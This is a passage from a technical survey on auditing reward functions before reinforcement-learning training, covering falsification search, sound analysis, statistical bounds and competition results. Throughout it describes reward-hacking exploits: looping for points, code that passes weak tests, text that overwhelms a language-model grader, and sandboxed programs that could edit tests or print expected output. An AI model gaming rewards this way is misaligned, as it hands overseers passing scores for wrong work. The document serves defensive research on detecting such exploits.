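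The bandit method of Zhang and colleagues avoids the need for a common scale by scoring one half of the requirement at a time, and only at moments when the other half has already failed. In a reward audit, this could mean raising the reward while considering only runs that fail the task. They tested the method on 60 requirements, and it did better than Breach. Its performance hardly changed when they multiplied outputs by factors between 0.01 and 1,000. The method relies on each half being easy to violate separately. Failing a task is usually easy, since the agent can stand still, but earning a high reward may not be.

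### How close existing work comes

No published study appears to have run S-TaLiRo or Breach on a reward function before training. The audit formula combines parts that researchers have tested separately, so its performance on real reward functions is unknown. Several studies combine falsification with reinforcement learning, but they look for faults in an agent or a controller rather than in a reward function. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, searches for starting states and inputs that make a system violate a safety requirement written in temporal logic.

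The nearest precedent is *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019). Its reward function is a neural network that predicts how a user would rate each step of a trajectory. An optimizer constructs imaginary trajectories, the user rates them, and the network trains on the ratings. The optimizer constructs some trajectories to maximize the predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the network wrongly rates as good. The agent is deployed only after this process, so the user can correct the reward function before any agent exploits it.

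The method adds a second term to the objective and maximizes J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where τ is a trajectory, J is the predicted reward or another measure of how useful a rating would be, and p is a learned estimate of how likely the trajectory is in the environment. Increasing λ keeps the search closer to realistic behaviour, while a small λ lets it propose situations that the environment may never produce and that users may find hard to judge.

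Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users, who rated behaviour by a known true reward. One task was to steer a point to a goal while avoiding a trap. The finished agent never entered the trap, while agents whose reward models had learned only from real runs failed 75 percent of the time. The experimenters started the real runs far from the trap, which they rarely reached, so that unrealistic trajectories would help. In a car-racing game, where training and test situations were similar, restricting the search to feasible trajectories worked best. The method also used three other kinds of trajectory, so the result does not isolate the effect of searching for high reward.

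*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a reward function written by a person, which is closer to the usual situation in an audit. But its search for faults requires a training run, because it trains a policy on that reward function and then asks people to compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy. It lowers the reward only where the original was too high.

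Ordinary advice on testing before training covers much less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the reward separately before a run. Its sample test steps through an environment 100 times and checks, among other things, that the reward is a number of the right type, a check that the boat race in CoastRunners would pass.

### Four places to search

An attacker can look for counterexamples in at least four spaces, which differ in cost and in the mistakes they allow.

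| What the attacker varies | Cost of one try | What it can wrongly report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| inputs of the reward code | one call to the reward code | inputs that no behaviour produces | exploits that depend on how the environment responds |
| action sequences | one simulation | runs too fragile for a policy to repeat | long or finely timed sequences |
| small policies | one or more simulations | exploits that a more capable policy would give up for something better | exploits that need memory or complex choices |
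| samples from the starting policy | one attempt by the policy, plus scoring | exploits that training would not reinforce | exploits that are rare at first |

All four can also report false exploits if the correctness check is wrong.

Searching the inputs of the reward code takes the least computation because it doesn't run the environment. Ray did this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to make it fail. Ray fuzzed reward programs for arithmetic answers, structured commands to software tools, and short Python functions, running each wrong answer through a faulty program and a stricter version of it to find answers that only the faulty one accepted. The experiments needed no graphics processors. The faulty programs accepted 83 percent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 percent of the wrong commands and 56 percent of the wrong functions. Since Ray planted the faults,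 these figures show that fuzzing can expose such bugs, but not how common they are.

Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that counted as wrong. All ten contained the correct number but lacked the final-answer marker that Ray's stricter version required. Some designers would call that a correct answer in the wrong format. Jsonschema accepted none of 80 bad commands because it could not parse any of them. The test never reached the rules that judge a command's content, so it doesn't show that those rules work.

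Generated inputs may also differ from what a trained agent produces. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes testing its grader by altering a correct sequence of actions in ways that should either preserve or destroy its validity. In separate experiments that used the grader as a reward function, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code in the text of its actions. This code overwhelmed the language model that did part of the grading, which then accepted wrong runs. Small changes to a correct run would probably not include such text. The benchmark's developers fixed the fault by adding a style check.

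In the six-cell example, the reward code receives a list of positions. An attacker who could write any list could write one in which the agent jumps from cell 0 to cell 2 in one move and collects the point. No sequence of moves produces that jump, so the reported exploit would be false.

Searching action sequences avoids this mistake because the simulator computes every position. It is also the closest match to ordinary falsification. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, searched Super Mario Bros. in a similar way for dangerous situations, although they used the results to test a trained agent. The search is difficult because a run of 1,000 steps with two controls has 2,000 values to set. Control points reduce this number but exclude some exploits. The loop in the six-cell example reverses direction at least four times, so a search with three control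 points joined by straight lines could not produce it.

A single sequence that earned a high reward may also fail when the agent tries it again if the environment has random disturbances. Repeating the sequence under several disturbances filters out such cases but multiplies the number of simulations.

A small policy chooses each action from the current situation, so a simple agent can repeat any exploit it produces. A linear policy that turns ten measurements into two controls has 22 numbers to set, however long the run lasts. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) similarly replaces a trained neural controller with a program made of one or a few linear controllers, which runs faster, and searches for safety violations with simulated annealing. Before training there is no neural controller to imitate, so an audit would have to search over the small policies themselves.

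In the six-cell example, there are 3⁵ = 243 policies that assign one fixed move to each of the first five cells. Twelve of them enter cell 2 five times, so a random draw finds the exploit about once in 20 tries, compared with once in 3,700 for random action sequences. But none of these policies can earn 6 points. With the original rewards, a search over them would rank the loop as the best behaviour, although a policy that keeps track of time does better by finishing.

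Ray trained an even simpler policy, which learned only how often to use each template in a fixed set of answers. Trained on the faulty arithmetic program, it reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict version accepted only 17 percent of its answers. With the strict version as the reward, the average reward and the share of correct answers were both about 0.91. Answers that exploited the faults were therefore easy for a learner to reinforce once they were among its options. Ray does not claim that a neural network would exploit the faults at the same rate, since it would first have to produce such answers.

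Sampling from the starting policy measures how often it already produces solutions that exploit the reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used short Python exercises from MBPP, which has about three tests per exercise, and MBPP+, which adds about a hundred more for each. Before training a small language model, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise and calculated what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The model then trained with the original tests as its reward. Exercises with higher fractions before training tended to be those where the model later earned more reward for solutions that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean exactly the same order).

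However, 16 samples can be too few to rule out a high false-positive rate. In each of the three model families that Zhang tested, one exercise showed no false positives before training, yet more than half of its rewarded solutions during training failed the extra tests. The starting models had passed the original tests on these exercises only one to four times in 16 attempts. Even zero failures among four passing solutions is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 60 percent.

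The result also depends heavily on the starting policy. If the agent in the six-cell example chooses among its three moves at random, a 95 percent chance of seeing the five-entry loop requires about 11,000 runs. If the agent never stands still and moves right 60 percent of the time, it produces the loop about once in 52 runs. Propensity alone is not enough to predict what training will reinforce, so Lyu and colleagues multiply it by the false-positive rate to get exposure.

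An attacker can use information about the starting policy when searching action sequences. Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification, which accepts any failure, from most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the failure with the highest probability. In a reward audit, that probability could be the chance that the starting policy takes the actions in the sequence. The search would then favour exploits that the policy is likely to reach by chance but, unlike plain sampling, could still find rare ones.

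### The correctness check

Each of these searches needs a correctness check, because both exploits and good work can earn high reward. In the original six-cell example, an optimizer that only maximized reward would return the 6-point run, which reaches the goal. It would miss the loop, even though the loop earns more than the intended run.

Errors in the check become errors in the audit. Zhang examined all 2,821 solutions from one model family that earned reward during training but failed the extra tests. Only about 48 percent were definitely wrong programs under written rules that a person had approved. Most of the others failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an invalid input, followed a different convention or timed out. Treating every failure as an exploit would have produced a count about twice the true number.

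The main objection to this approach is that a designer who can state the task precisely enough to check it could reward the agent for satisfying that statement, and would then have no faulty reward function to audit. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) propose STL as an alternative to handwritten rewards because agents exploit bad ones, and they tested it on a simulated robot arm and on cruise control. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) also uses the robustness of a task statement as the reward, and its method taught a robot to place toast.

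In the six-cell example, the objection is right. The designer could reward only reaching cell 5, and the loop would earn nothing. An agent that moves at random reaches cell 5 in about 7 percent of runs, so it would receive enough reward to start learning. But on a row of 50 cells with 100 moves, it would almost never reach the end. "Position exceeds 48.5" would still be a good check, but a reward given only for satisfying it would give the agent almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards along the way, which can let a loop earn reward.

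Using robustness as the reward helps because it measures how close the agent came to satisfying the task. But the robustness of "always" depends on the worst moment, so once an agent has badly broken a safety requirement, nothing it does afterward can raise the robustness. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards changes in robustness, notes that the learning signal then disappears, and adds terms to restore it. Because the reward then contains more than the task statement, an audit could use the original statement to check whether an agent can gain reward from the added terms while failing the task.

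Some checks are too slow to use in training but fast enough for an audit. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a small model made 76,800 attempts. At one minute each, a person would need 1,280 hours to judge them all, but could judge the 100 most suspicious runs from an audit in less than two hours. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the user knows which behaviour is good but should be asked as little as possible.

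A check can also be useful without covering the whole task. "The boat crossed the finishing line" doesn't cover speed or collisions, but it is enough to expose the boat that circles in the lagoon. An audit with a partial check can find only the failures that the check covers. But training on a partial check gives the agent a reason to neglect everything else, so the boat might finish slowly and with damage.

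When a check is automatic, fast and reasonably complete, the designer should probably use it as the reward. Zhang trained the same models with the extra tests in place of the originals. In the main model family, this removed the inflated reward, and the models did about as well on new exercises as those trained on the original tests (0.2 percentage points better). But the extra tests are then no longer an independent check. A solution that exploits a gap in them would pass both the reward and the audit, so the designer needs to keep some tests hidden from training or find another way to judge the solutions.

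## Theory: what an empty search proves, and what sound analysis proves

When a search finds no counterexample, every run it tried met the requirement. What the designer can conclude from this depends on how the search chose the runs. If it drew them independently from the same distribution, the designer can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often violations occur. That limit doesn't apply if an optimizer chose each run based on the earlier ones. A sound analysis is based on the code of the reward function and the environment rather than on sampled runs.

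### Clean samples and the violation rate

Kalra and Paddock's calculation for miles driven without a death also applies to clean runs. If a fraction p of the runs drawn in some fixed way violate the requirement, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten clean runs give an upper bound of 26 percent, and 100 give 3 percent. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound of 0.50 percent from 593 clean runs in an audit of rewards for citing sources. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is approximately 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many runs.

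The runs have to be independent. Sixteen attempts at one programming exercise provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 16 exercises, because attempts at the same exercise tend to fail together. If a designer changes the reward function until a particular set of runs shows no exploits, those runs no longer give a valid bound, because the designer fitted the repair to them. The repaired reward function has to be tested on freshly sampled runs.

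An optimizer breaks the conditions by design, since it moves towards inputs with low robustness. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) explain in *Part-X* that this selective sampling makes falsification tools fast but also makes an empty search hard to interpret. An empty guided search may well be better evidence than the same number of random runs, but nobody can express that evidence as a percentage without further assumptions. A designer who wants a percentage could use some of the runs for random sampling.

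### Training changes the distribution

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. In a reward audit, the samples usually come from the starting policy, and training is meant to change that policy's behaviour.

In the six-cell example, an untrained agent that moves at random produces the five-entry loop in 16 of 59,049 runs, or 0.027 percent. A search of 593 such runs has an 85 percent chance of missing the loop. If it does, the designer would correctly report that the untrained agent loops in at most 0.50 percent of runs. But an agent that sees only its current cell and always makes the same choice in a given cell does best by looping, so training could raise the rate to 100 percent.

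The change can be quick. The loop starts at odds of about 1 to 3,690. If each training update doubled those odds, the loop would make up more than half of runs after 12 updates. Real training is less regular, but it does reinforce behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives.

A designer might instead try to show that the starting policy produces the exploit too rarely for training to reinforce it. This takes many samples, because even a rare behaviour can appear often during training. Each training run that Liu and colleagues recorded contained 58,368 trajectories, so a behaviour with a constant rate of 0.5 percent would appear in about 290 of them. To push the upper bound on the exploit's rate below one in 58,368, the designer would need about 175,000 samples without the exploit, three times as many as in the training run. Even then, training could indirectly make an exploit more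 likely. For example, an agent that learns to reach cell 2 for the first point is much closer to the loop than one that moves at random.

### Convergence in the limit

Many optimizers provably find the lowest robustness eventually, and so does random sampling. If violations fill a fraction v of the input space, n uniform samples miss them all with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. But the designer can't use this guarantee to decide when to stop, because v is unknown.

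If a violation occurs only when each of ten inputs falls within a particular tenth of its range, then v is one in 10 billion. The chance of finding a violation in a million simulations is then about 0.01 percent. Reaching a 95 percent chance requires about 30 billion simulations.

To rule out violations of a given size anywhere, the samples would have to come close to every point. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) gives a formula for this. In a space with d dimensions and diameter D, the probability that n uniform samples come within a distance r of every point is at least

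1 − (√d · D/r)^d · (1 − (r/D)^d)ⁿ

For any fixed number of dimensions, this expression approaches 1 as n increases. But with ten dimensions and r equal to a tenth of the diameter, it is negative until n reaches about 345 billion, so the formula gives no guarantee for any smaller n.

Pedrielli and colleagues note that global optimizers are sure to reach the optimum eventually but often need many evaluations to get close. They add that local optimizers such as CMA-ES use fewer simulations but often get trapped in a poor local minimum. In either case, convergence applies only to inputs that the chosen control points can express.

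### How many simulations certainty would take

If the designer knows how fast robustness can change, a finite number of simulations is enough for certainty. Suppose that each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1, and that robustness changes by at most L times the largest change in any input. Robustness is then a Lipschitz function with constant L.

Divide the space into small cubes with sides of length 2e/L and simulate the centre of each. No point in a cube differs from the centre by more than e/L in any input, so its robustness is within e of the value at the centre. If every centre has a robustness above e, no violation exists anywhere. The number of cubes is

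(L/2e)^d

With L = 10 and e = 0.5, this is 100 simulations for two inputs and 10¹⁰, or ten billion, for ten inputs. Each extra input multiplies the total by ten, so the linear policies considered earlier, which have 22 parameters, would need 10²² simulations.

A better search method can't reduce this number in the worst case. Suppose that every simulation has returned a robustness of 0.3 and that one cube, with sides of length 0.1, contains no simulated point. Robustness could be 0.3 everywhere outside the cube and fall to −0.2 at its centre without changing faster than L allows. The simulations would return the same values with or without this violation, so no method that has skipped a cube can rule out a violation inside it. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) gives a version of this argument that covers methods that use slopes as well as values. Since a plain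 grid search already achieves the best possible worst case, *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) calls black-box optimization, judged by its worst case, "essentially doomed in high dimension".

The worst case is a function constructed so that the search misses its minimum. Most simulators don't behave this way, so guided searches often find a violation within a few hundred runs. The worst-case argument limits what an empty search can prove, but we can infer much less from it about how often a search finds a violation that exists.

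Certainty is harder to reach for reward functions because many of them are discontinuous. A target in CoastRunners gives points when the boat hits it and none when the boat misses by a centimetre, so no finite L exists. Even for a smooth reward, the designer would have to derive L from the code, because simulations used to estimate it could all miss a narrow dip.

When the number of possible inputs is small, exhaustive search avoids these difficulties. The six-cell example has 59,049 action sequences, and a designer who simulates all of them proves which exploits exist.

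### Falsifiers that report a probability

Some falsification tools estimate how the system would behave on inputs they haven't simulated. Part-X, from Pedrielli and colleagues, estimates what share of the input space violates the requirement. It divides the space into boxes, runs some simulations in each, and fits a Gaussian process to the results for each box. This statistical model predicts robustness at every other point in the box, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.

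Part-X classifies a box as satisfying the requirement if even a pessimistic prediction stays above zero throughout the box, and as violating it if even an optimistic prediction stays below zero throughout. It splits undecided boxes into smaller ones and simulates more inputs in them. It also keeps testing classified boxes, and reopens a box if new simulations cast doubt on its classification. The search ends when no undecided box is large enough to split or the budget runs out.

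The guarantee limits the volume that Part-X puts in the wrong class, and it rests on five assumptions:

- the input space is bounded and includes its edges
- robustness is bounded
- the space splits into regions within which robustness is smooth
- the first simulations in a box produce a model that passes cross-validation, meaning that it predicts simulations left out of the fit
- the parameters that govern how much and how fast the modelled robustness varies are known

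The last assumption constrains how fast robustness can vary, as L did in the covering argument. If robustness varies faster than the model allows, the model can miss a narrow violation between two simulated points and predict a comfortable margin there. The theory treats these parameters as known, but the tool estimates at least one of them from its own simulations. Even under the assumptions, Pedrielli and colleagues' method can't reduce the misclassified volume to zero, however long the search runs.

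In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) list the 95 percent bounds from Part-X, the only method in the falsification contest to supply any. They decline to analyse the bounds in depth, but some are hard to accept as they stand. For requirement CC4, which concerns the gap between the last two cars in a line of five, Part-X found no violation in ten searches and gave zero as both the lower and upper bound on the violating share. Other tools found violations of CC4, and the organizers' independent check confirmed them.

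A second requirement was that every gap in the line stay above a minimum. Part-X itself found violations in 9 of 10 searches with free-form inputs and in all 10 with a fixed format, but it still gave zero for both bounds on the share of inputs that violate the requirement. If robustness is continuous around a violating input, nearby inputs violate the requirement too, so the true share must be above zero. A likely cause is the number of input dimensions, which is 40 in the fixed format because the throttle and brake have 20 settings each. Halving each dimension once would produce about a trillion boxes, and Part-X had 2,000 simulations.

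Errors seem to occur in the other direction too. For one speed requirement on the automatic transmission, Part-X estimated that at least 3.4 percent of inputs violate the requirement. Random sampling should then need about 29 simulations on average to find a violation, but in the contest it needed 472. Unless the two methods encoded the inputs differently, the lower bound is far too high.

The simple bound for clean samples fits the evidence better. On CC4, ten random searches with a limit of 1,500 simulations each found no violations. If they all ran to the limit, the 15,000 clean samples put the share of violating inputs below 0.02 percent with 95 percent confidence. Other tools did find violations, which is consistent with the bound because it only limits how common they are.

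Another approach needs weaker assumptions about the shape of the robustness function. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) fits a simplified model to some simulations and uses the model's errors to set the width of an interval for robustness over a region of inputs. A poor model gives a wide interval instead of a false one, and if the interval includes zero, the method divides the region and tries again. But Pedrielli and colleagues point out that such a falsification method takes the sampling distribution as given. In a reward audit, its guarantee therefore has the same weakness as the bound for clean samples, because it applies to inputs drawn from that distribution and a trained policy draws them differently.

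### Sound analysis and its false alarms

A sound analysis covers every run that the program can produce, usually by considering a larger set, called an over-approximation, that also includes some impossible runs. For a reward audit, the analysis computes an upper bound on the reward of any run that fails the task. If the bound is below the threshold c, no exploit with a reward of c or more exists, and the analysis clears the reward function. If the bound is c or higher, the analysis raises an alarm. The alarm may be false because the run with the highest reward may be impossible.

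Because of Rice's theorem, no improvement in the tools will remove all false alarms. Suppose that a reward program runs another program, P, and awards 10 points if P finishes. An analysis that always computed the exact maximum reward would also determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. An analysis that always gives an answer and never underestimates the maximum must therefore overestimate it for some programs.

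In return, a sound bound holds for every policy, because it covers every possible run. Training only changes which of those runs the agent produces, so a clearance obtained before training remains valid afterwards, as long as the analysed code matches the code that runs.

### Bounds for the six cells

In the six-cell example, the simplest sound analysis uses only the largest reward for a single move. Reaching the goal earns 3 points, more than any other move, and a run has at most ten moves, so no run can earn more than 30 points. This bound is correct but far too high, because reaching the goal ends the run and so can earn points only once.

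A better analysis uses two facts. The agent must leave cell 2 before it can enter again, so it can enter at most once every two moves, or five times in ten. The goal gives its 3 points only once. The resulting upper bound is 5 + 3 = 8 points. No run earns 8, because the agent can't use the same moves both to enter cell 2 and to walk to the goal. After k entries, which take at least 2k moves, it needs three more moves to reach cell 5. With ten moves, k can be at most 3, so the true maximum is 3 + 3 = 6.

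An audit needs the corresponding figures for runs that never reach the goal. In the table, "repaired marker" means that cell 2 gives a reward only on the first entry.

| Method | Original: all runs | Original: unfinished runs | Repaired: all runs | Repaired: unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest payment per move | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| entries and single goal payment | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
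| true maximum | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The threshold c is still 4. With the original marker, both analyses raise an alarm about unfinished runs, and the alarm is correct because the loop earns 5 points. After the repair, an unfinished run can earn at most 1 point, so the exploit is gone. Both analyses still raise an alarm, because neither tracks whether the marker has already given its reward. A search would never raise this false alarm, because it reports only runs that the simulator has produced.

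If the analysis also tracks whether the marker has given its reward, the bound for unfinished runs falls to 1, and the analysis can verify the repaired reward function. Tracking more facts makes an analysis more precise but increases the number of cases it has to consider. In a game with 30 markers, tracking which ones have given their reward creates 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion.

The six cells are simple enough for an exact calculation. The designer can work backwards from the last move to find the most that the agent can still earn from each cell with each number of moves left. With the original marker, this takes 5 cells × 10 moves × 3 choices = 150 calculations, instead of checking all 59,049 complete runs. Recording the best choice at each step also gives the best run. Over-approximation usually gives a bound without a run that reaches it, and in this example no run reaches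 the bound of 8.

### What each combination of results means

A designer who uses both methods can get four combinations of results.

| Search | Analysis | What the designer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| finds a counterexample | raises an alarm | The exploit exists and the reward function needs repair. Whether training would reach the exploit is a separate matter. |
| finds a counterexample | clears the reward function | Something is wrong. The analysed model may differ from the running code, or one of the tools may have a bug. |
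| finds nothing | clears the reward function | No exploit of the stated kind exists in the modelled environment, for any policy. The empty search adds nothing to the proof, but is a useful check on the model. |
| finds nothing | raises an alarm | The exploit may be real or impossible. Independent clean samples limit how often the sampled policy produces it, and nothing more. |

The last combination is probably the most common for a complicated reward function. Corso and colleagues take the practical view that when a search finds no failure, confidence grows with more sampling, although proving that no failure exists could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

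Even a clearance is only as good as the correctness check. If the check accepts bad work, the analysis accepts it too.

### Where no useful sound analysis exists

The rewards used to train language models often include components that nobody can analyse in this way, such as a language model that grades answers. Corso and colleagues write that engineers can verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. The analysis also needs a formal task requirement, and there is no formal definition of a good essay or a helpful answer. If the grading model gives marks from 0 to 10, then 10 is still a sound upper bound on the mark for any answer, but that bound alone can't rule out full marks for a lone "{".

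Another is a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs whatever program the agent has written and tests it. Here the agent's behaviour is a program, so Turing's result applies directly. A sound analysis has to assume the program might do anything the sandbox permits, which could include editing the tests, stopping the clock or printing the expected output, so it would raise an alarm for almost any reward that relies on such a sandbox.

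The designer can often restrict the program instead of analysing it. If the sandbox correctly denies the program write access to the test files, the program can't edit them, whatever its code looks like. This doesn't prevent other exploits, such as passing the tests by memorizing their answers.

Limits on each part of the reward can help too. Suppose a coding reward gives 3 points for passing the tests and up to 2 points for a judge's opinion of the style, with c set to 4. Code that fails the tests can earn at most 2 points, so it can't be an exploit of that size, whatever score the judge gives. Showing this takes only simple arithmetic and no knowledge of how the judge works. Wrong code that passes the tests could still be an exploit.

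### Using the bound to direct the search

The arithmetic in that example also narrows the attacker's search. Text that flatters the judge is useless when the code fails the tests, so all the effort can go into finding incorrect programs that pass them.

In the six-cell example, such a bound rules out most sequences. An unfinished run that first enters cell 2 on move 5 or later has at most five moves left, enough for two more entries, so it earns at most 3 points. It therefore cannot be an exploit, and the search can skip it. About 68 percent of the 59,049 sequences either fall into this group or never reach cell 2. The 688 sequences that earn at least 4 points without finishing are all among the rest, so a random draw from the remaining sequences finds one about once in 28 tries instead of once in 86.

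The same procedure, known as branch and bound, also works for larger problems. The designer divides the possible behaviours into groups, computes a bound for each, discards every group whose bound is below c and searches the others. Part-X works similarly but uses statistical predictions instead of sound bounds. It can therefore handle a simulator without access to its code, but it may discard a group that contains a violation.

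The search also helps the analysis. Any run it finds gives a lower limit on the maximum reward, while the analysis gives an upper limit. If a search of the original six cells has found a run worth 6 points, and the upper limit is 8, the maximum is 6, 7 or 8. If a sharper analysis brings the upper limit down to 6, the designer knows the exact maximum and can stop.

When the search can't reproduce an alarm, the failed attempt may show which fact the analysis lacks. With the repaired marker, the bound of 5 for unfinished runs comes from counting a reward for all five entries. The designer can replay those entries in the simulator, which gives a reward for the first but not the second. The missing fact is that the marker gives a reward only once, and adding it to the analysis lowers the bound to 1. If the second entry had also earned a reward, the replay would have been a counterexample confirming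 the alarm.

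## Tool competitions: how often search finds violations that exist

A search that finds nothing may have missed a violation. To measure how likely a search is to miss one, someone has to run it many times on a requirement that the system can violate and count how often it finds nothing. The best source of such counts is ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify machines controlled by software.

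Khandait and colleagues describe the falsification category of the 2026 edition, in which eight tools searched the same simulators for violations of the same requirements. The simulators include the automatic transmission, a line of five cars, a pacemaker and the system that stops a fighter jet from hitting the ground. Each team ran its own tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. Teams could choose their own input format, use a fixed one, or enter both ways. The organizers also list results for plain random sampling.

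Teams submit inputs that they report as violations, and an independent program checks that each input is allowed and does break the requirement. The program could not confirm some violations reported by the tool FalCAuN, which samples the output only at intervals and misses what happens in between. The program also rejected some valid inputs to a fuel controller, because their throttle values were just below the limit of 61.2 degrees and were rounded up to it in the export file.

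### Two easy requirements and two hard ones

The organizers identify requirements by short codes. Every tool that entered results for these two in the fixed format violated them in all ten searches:

- AT53: after the transmission shifts into third gear, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds
- CC1: the last two cars in the line must never be more than 40 apart

These two defeated several tools:

- AT1: the car must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds
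- CC4: from any moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with the last two cars at least 8 apart must begin within 30 seconds

The table gives the number of successful searches out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. FalCAuN is missing because it doesn't support the fixed format.

| Tool | How it searches | AT53 | CC1 | AT1 | CC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random sampling | draws inputs uniformly | 10 (1.5) | 10 (16.4) | 0 | 0 |
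| ARIsTEO | searches a fast approximate model first | 10 (1.7) | 10 (8.5) | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing with an engineer's hints | 10 (13.1) | 10 (32.5) | 0 | 1 (557) |
| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 10 (13) | 10 (5.1) | 10 (30.7) | 8 (43.6) |
| FlexiFal | decision tree fitted to earlier runs | 10 (75) | 10 (192) | no entry | no entry |
| ForeSee | tree search over the parts of the formula | 10 (1.3) | 10 (38.8) | 8 (472.6) | 8 (522.8) |
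| GLLMPro | asks a language model, GPT-5 | 10 (1.7) | 10 (2.4) | 10 (1) | no entry |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimization | 10 (4.1) | 10 (18.0) | 5 (1,131.7) | 1 (1,387.3) |

The transmission and the line of cars together have 16 requirements in the fixed format, and the checker has confirmed a violation of each. Six of the methods in the table have results for all 16, with 160 searches per method. The organizers' figures add up to 136 successful searches for random sampling, 124 for ARIsTEO, 133 for ATheNA, 141 for Ψ-TaLiRo, 143 for ForeSee and 158 for CRLFal. The tools other than CRLFal therefore missed an existing violation in about 11 to 23 percent of searches, and ARIsTEO and ATheNA did slightly worse than random sampling.

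These figures probably understate how much the tools miss. They include only violations that some tool has found, so the hardest ones are left out. Ψ-TaLiRo was also at a disadvantage because it spent a single budget of 1,500 simulations on all of a model's requirements together. The same toolbox found a violation of AT1 in all ten searches, after 30.5 simulations on average, when it used a different optimizer, Part-X, and a separate budget for each requirement.

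Each tool fails mostly on a few requirements, and these differ between tools. ForeSee did well on CC4 but failed all ten times on CC2, where random sampling found a violation every time after about 12 simulations. Repeating a failed search with the same tool may therefore achieve little. Running both ForeSee and random sampling on each of the 16 requirements would miss violations in about 4 of 160 runs, compared with 17 for ForeSee alone and 24 for random sampling alone. This doubles the simulation budget, but doubling ForeSee's budget would probably not have helped on CC2.

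### Why some violations are hard to find

AT1 is hard for random sampling because the car exceeds 120 in time only if the throttle stays close to its maximum. A person who knows what a throttle does would try full throttle first, but the ten random searches never produced such a run, even though they tried 15,000 inputs in total if all of them ran to their limit.

CC4 has no such obvious answer. To violate it, the gap between the last two cars must dip below 8 at least once every five seconds or so, for more than half a minute. The search controls only the first car, so it must produce these dips through the three cars in between. It sets 40 numbers, and the robustness reflects only one moment of the run, so most changes that bring a violation closer don't improve the robustness.

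For the transmission's gear requirements, the input format matters more than the optimizer. Random sampling violated AT51, the first-gear version of AT53, in one of ten searches with free-form inputs, but in all ten with the fixed format, after about 20 simulations. The fixed format lets the throttle and brake jump to a new value, which presumably makes the gearbox shift in and out of first gear quickly. A designer who audits with smooth inputs could run thousands of simulations without finding this fault.

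In 2026 no tool found a violation of the requirement on the steam condenser, whose neural-network controller must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. But *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that the tool FReaK found violations in all ten of its searches with free-form inputs, after 45.1 simulations on average. FReaK did not compete in 2026, so anyone who saw only that year's results might have thought the controller was safe.

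FReaK fits a linear model to a few simulations and computes which states this model can reach. A solver then picks the reachable trajectory with the lowest robustness, and the simulator checks it. If the real system doesn't violate the requirement, FReaK adds the run to its data and fits the model again.

### Synthetic problems

For most requirements, the only evidence that a violation exists is that some tool has found one. Purpose-built problems could provide better evidence, because their designers can choose where to put the violations.

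The 2025 competition introduced five synthetic problems, SB1 to SB5, generated by a program called FalBenchGen. Each is a neural network trained on input and output traces that satisfy a chosen STL formula. The inputs last 24 seconds and hold each value for at least six seconds, so a search has at most eight numbers to set. Even so, only one tool found a violation of SB1 in 2026, in three of ten searches, and no tool found a violation of SB2 in either year. The organizers call SB2 an interesting challenge for future editions but don't claim that it has a violation, so the failed searches on it can't yet count as misses.

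Synthetic problems are still useful because nobody can guess the answer from what the signals mean, as they might if a signal were called "throttle" instead of "b". The competition can also generate new problems that no team has had years to tune its tool for.

A reward designer can apply the same idea by planting exploits, for example by removing one check from a copy of the reward function and counting how often the search finds the gap. The result would apply only to exploits that resemble the planted ones, but it would show how well the search works in the designer's own environment.

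### ATheNA: the search or the engineer?

ATheNA combines robustness with a manual score, which an engineer writes for each requirement. For the competition, its team wrote these scores by reverse-engineering the models. The manual score for AT1 rewards inputs that keep the throttle high for the first 17 seconds and the brake low. The one for AT51 nearly specifies a violating input, since it rewards throttle settings close to 35, 0 and 50 percent at the first three control points. On AT51 the manual score has all the weight, so robustness doesn't guide the search.

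A success with such a hint is partly due to the engineer. With free-form inputs, ATheNA violated AT51 in five of ten searches, compared with one for random sampling. But on AT1 it failed in every search in both formats, although its hint describes the solution almost completely. On AT54, the fourth-gear version, ATheNA relied entirely on a hint about the shape of the throttle and brake signals. It failed all ten free-form searches, while random sampling succeeded in three, so the hint probably steered the search away from the fault.

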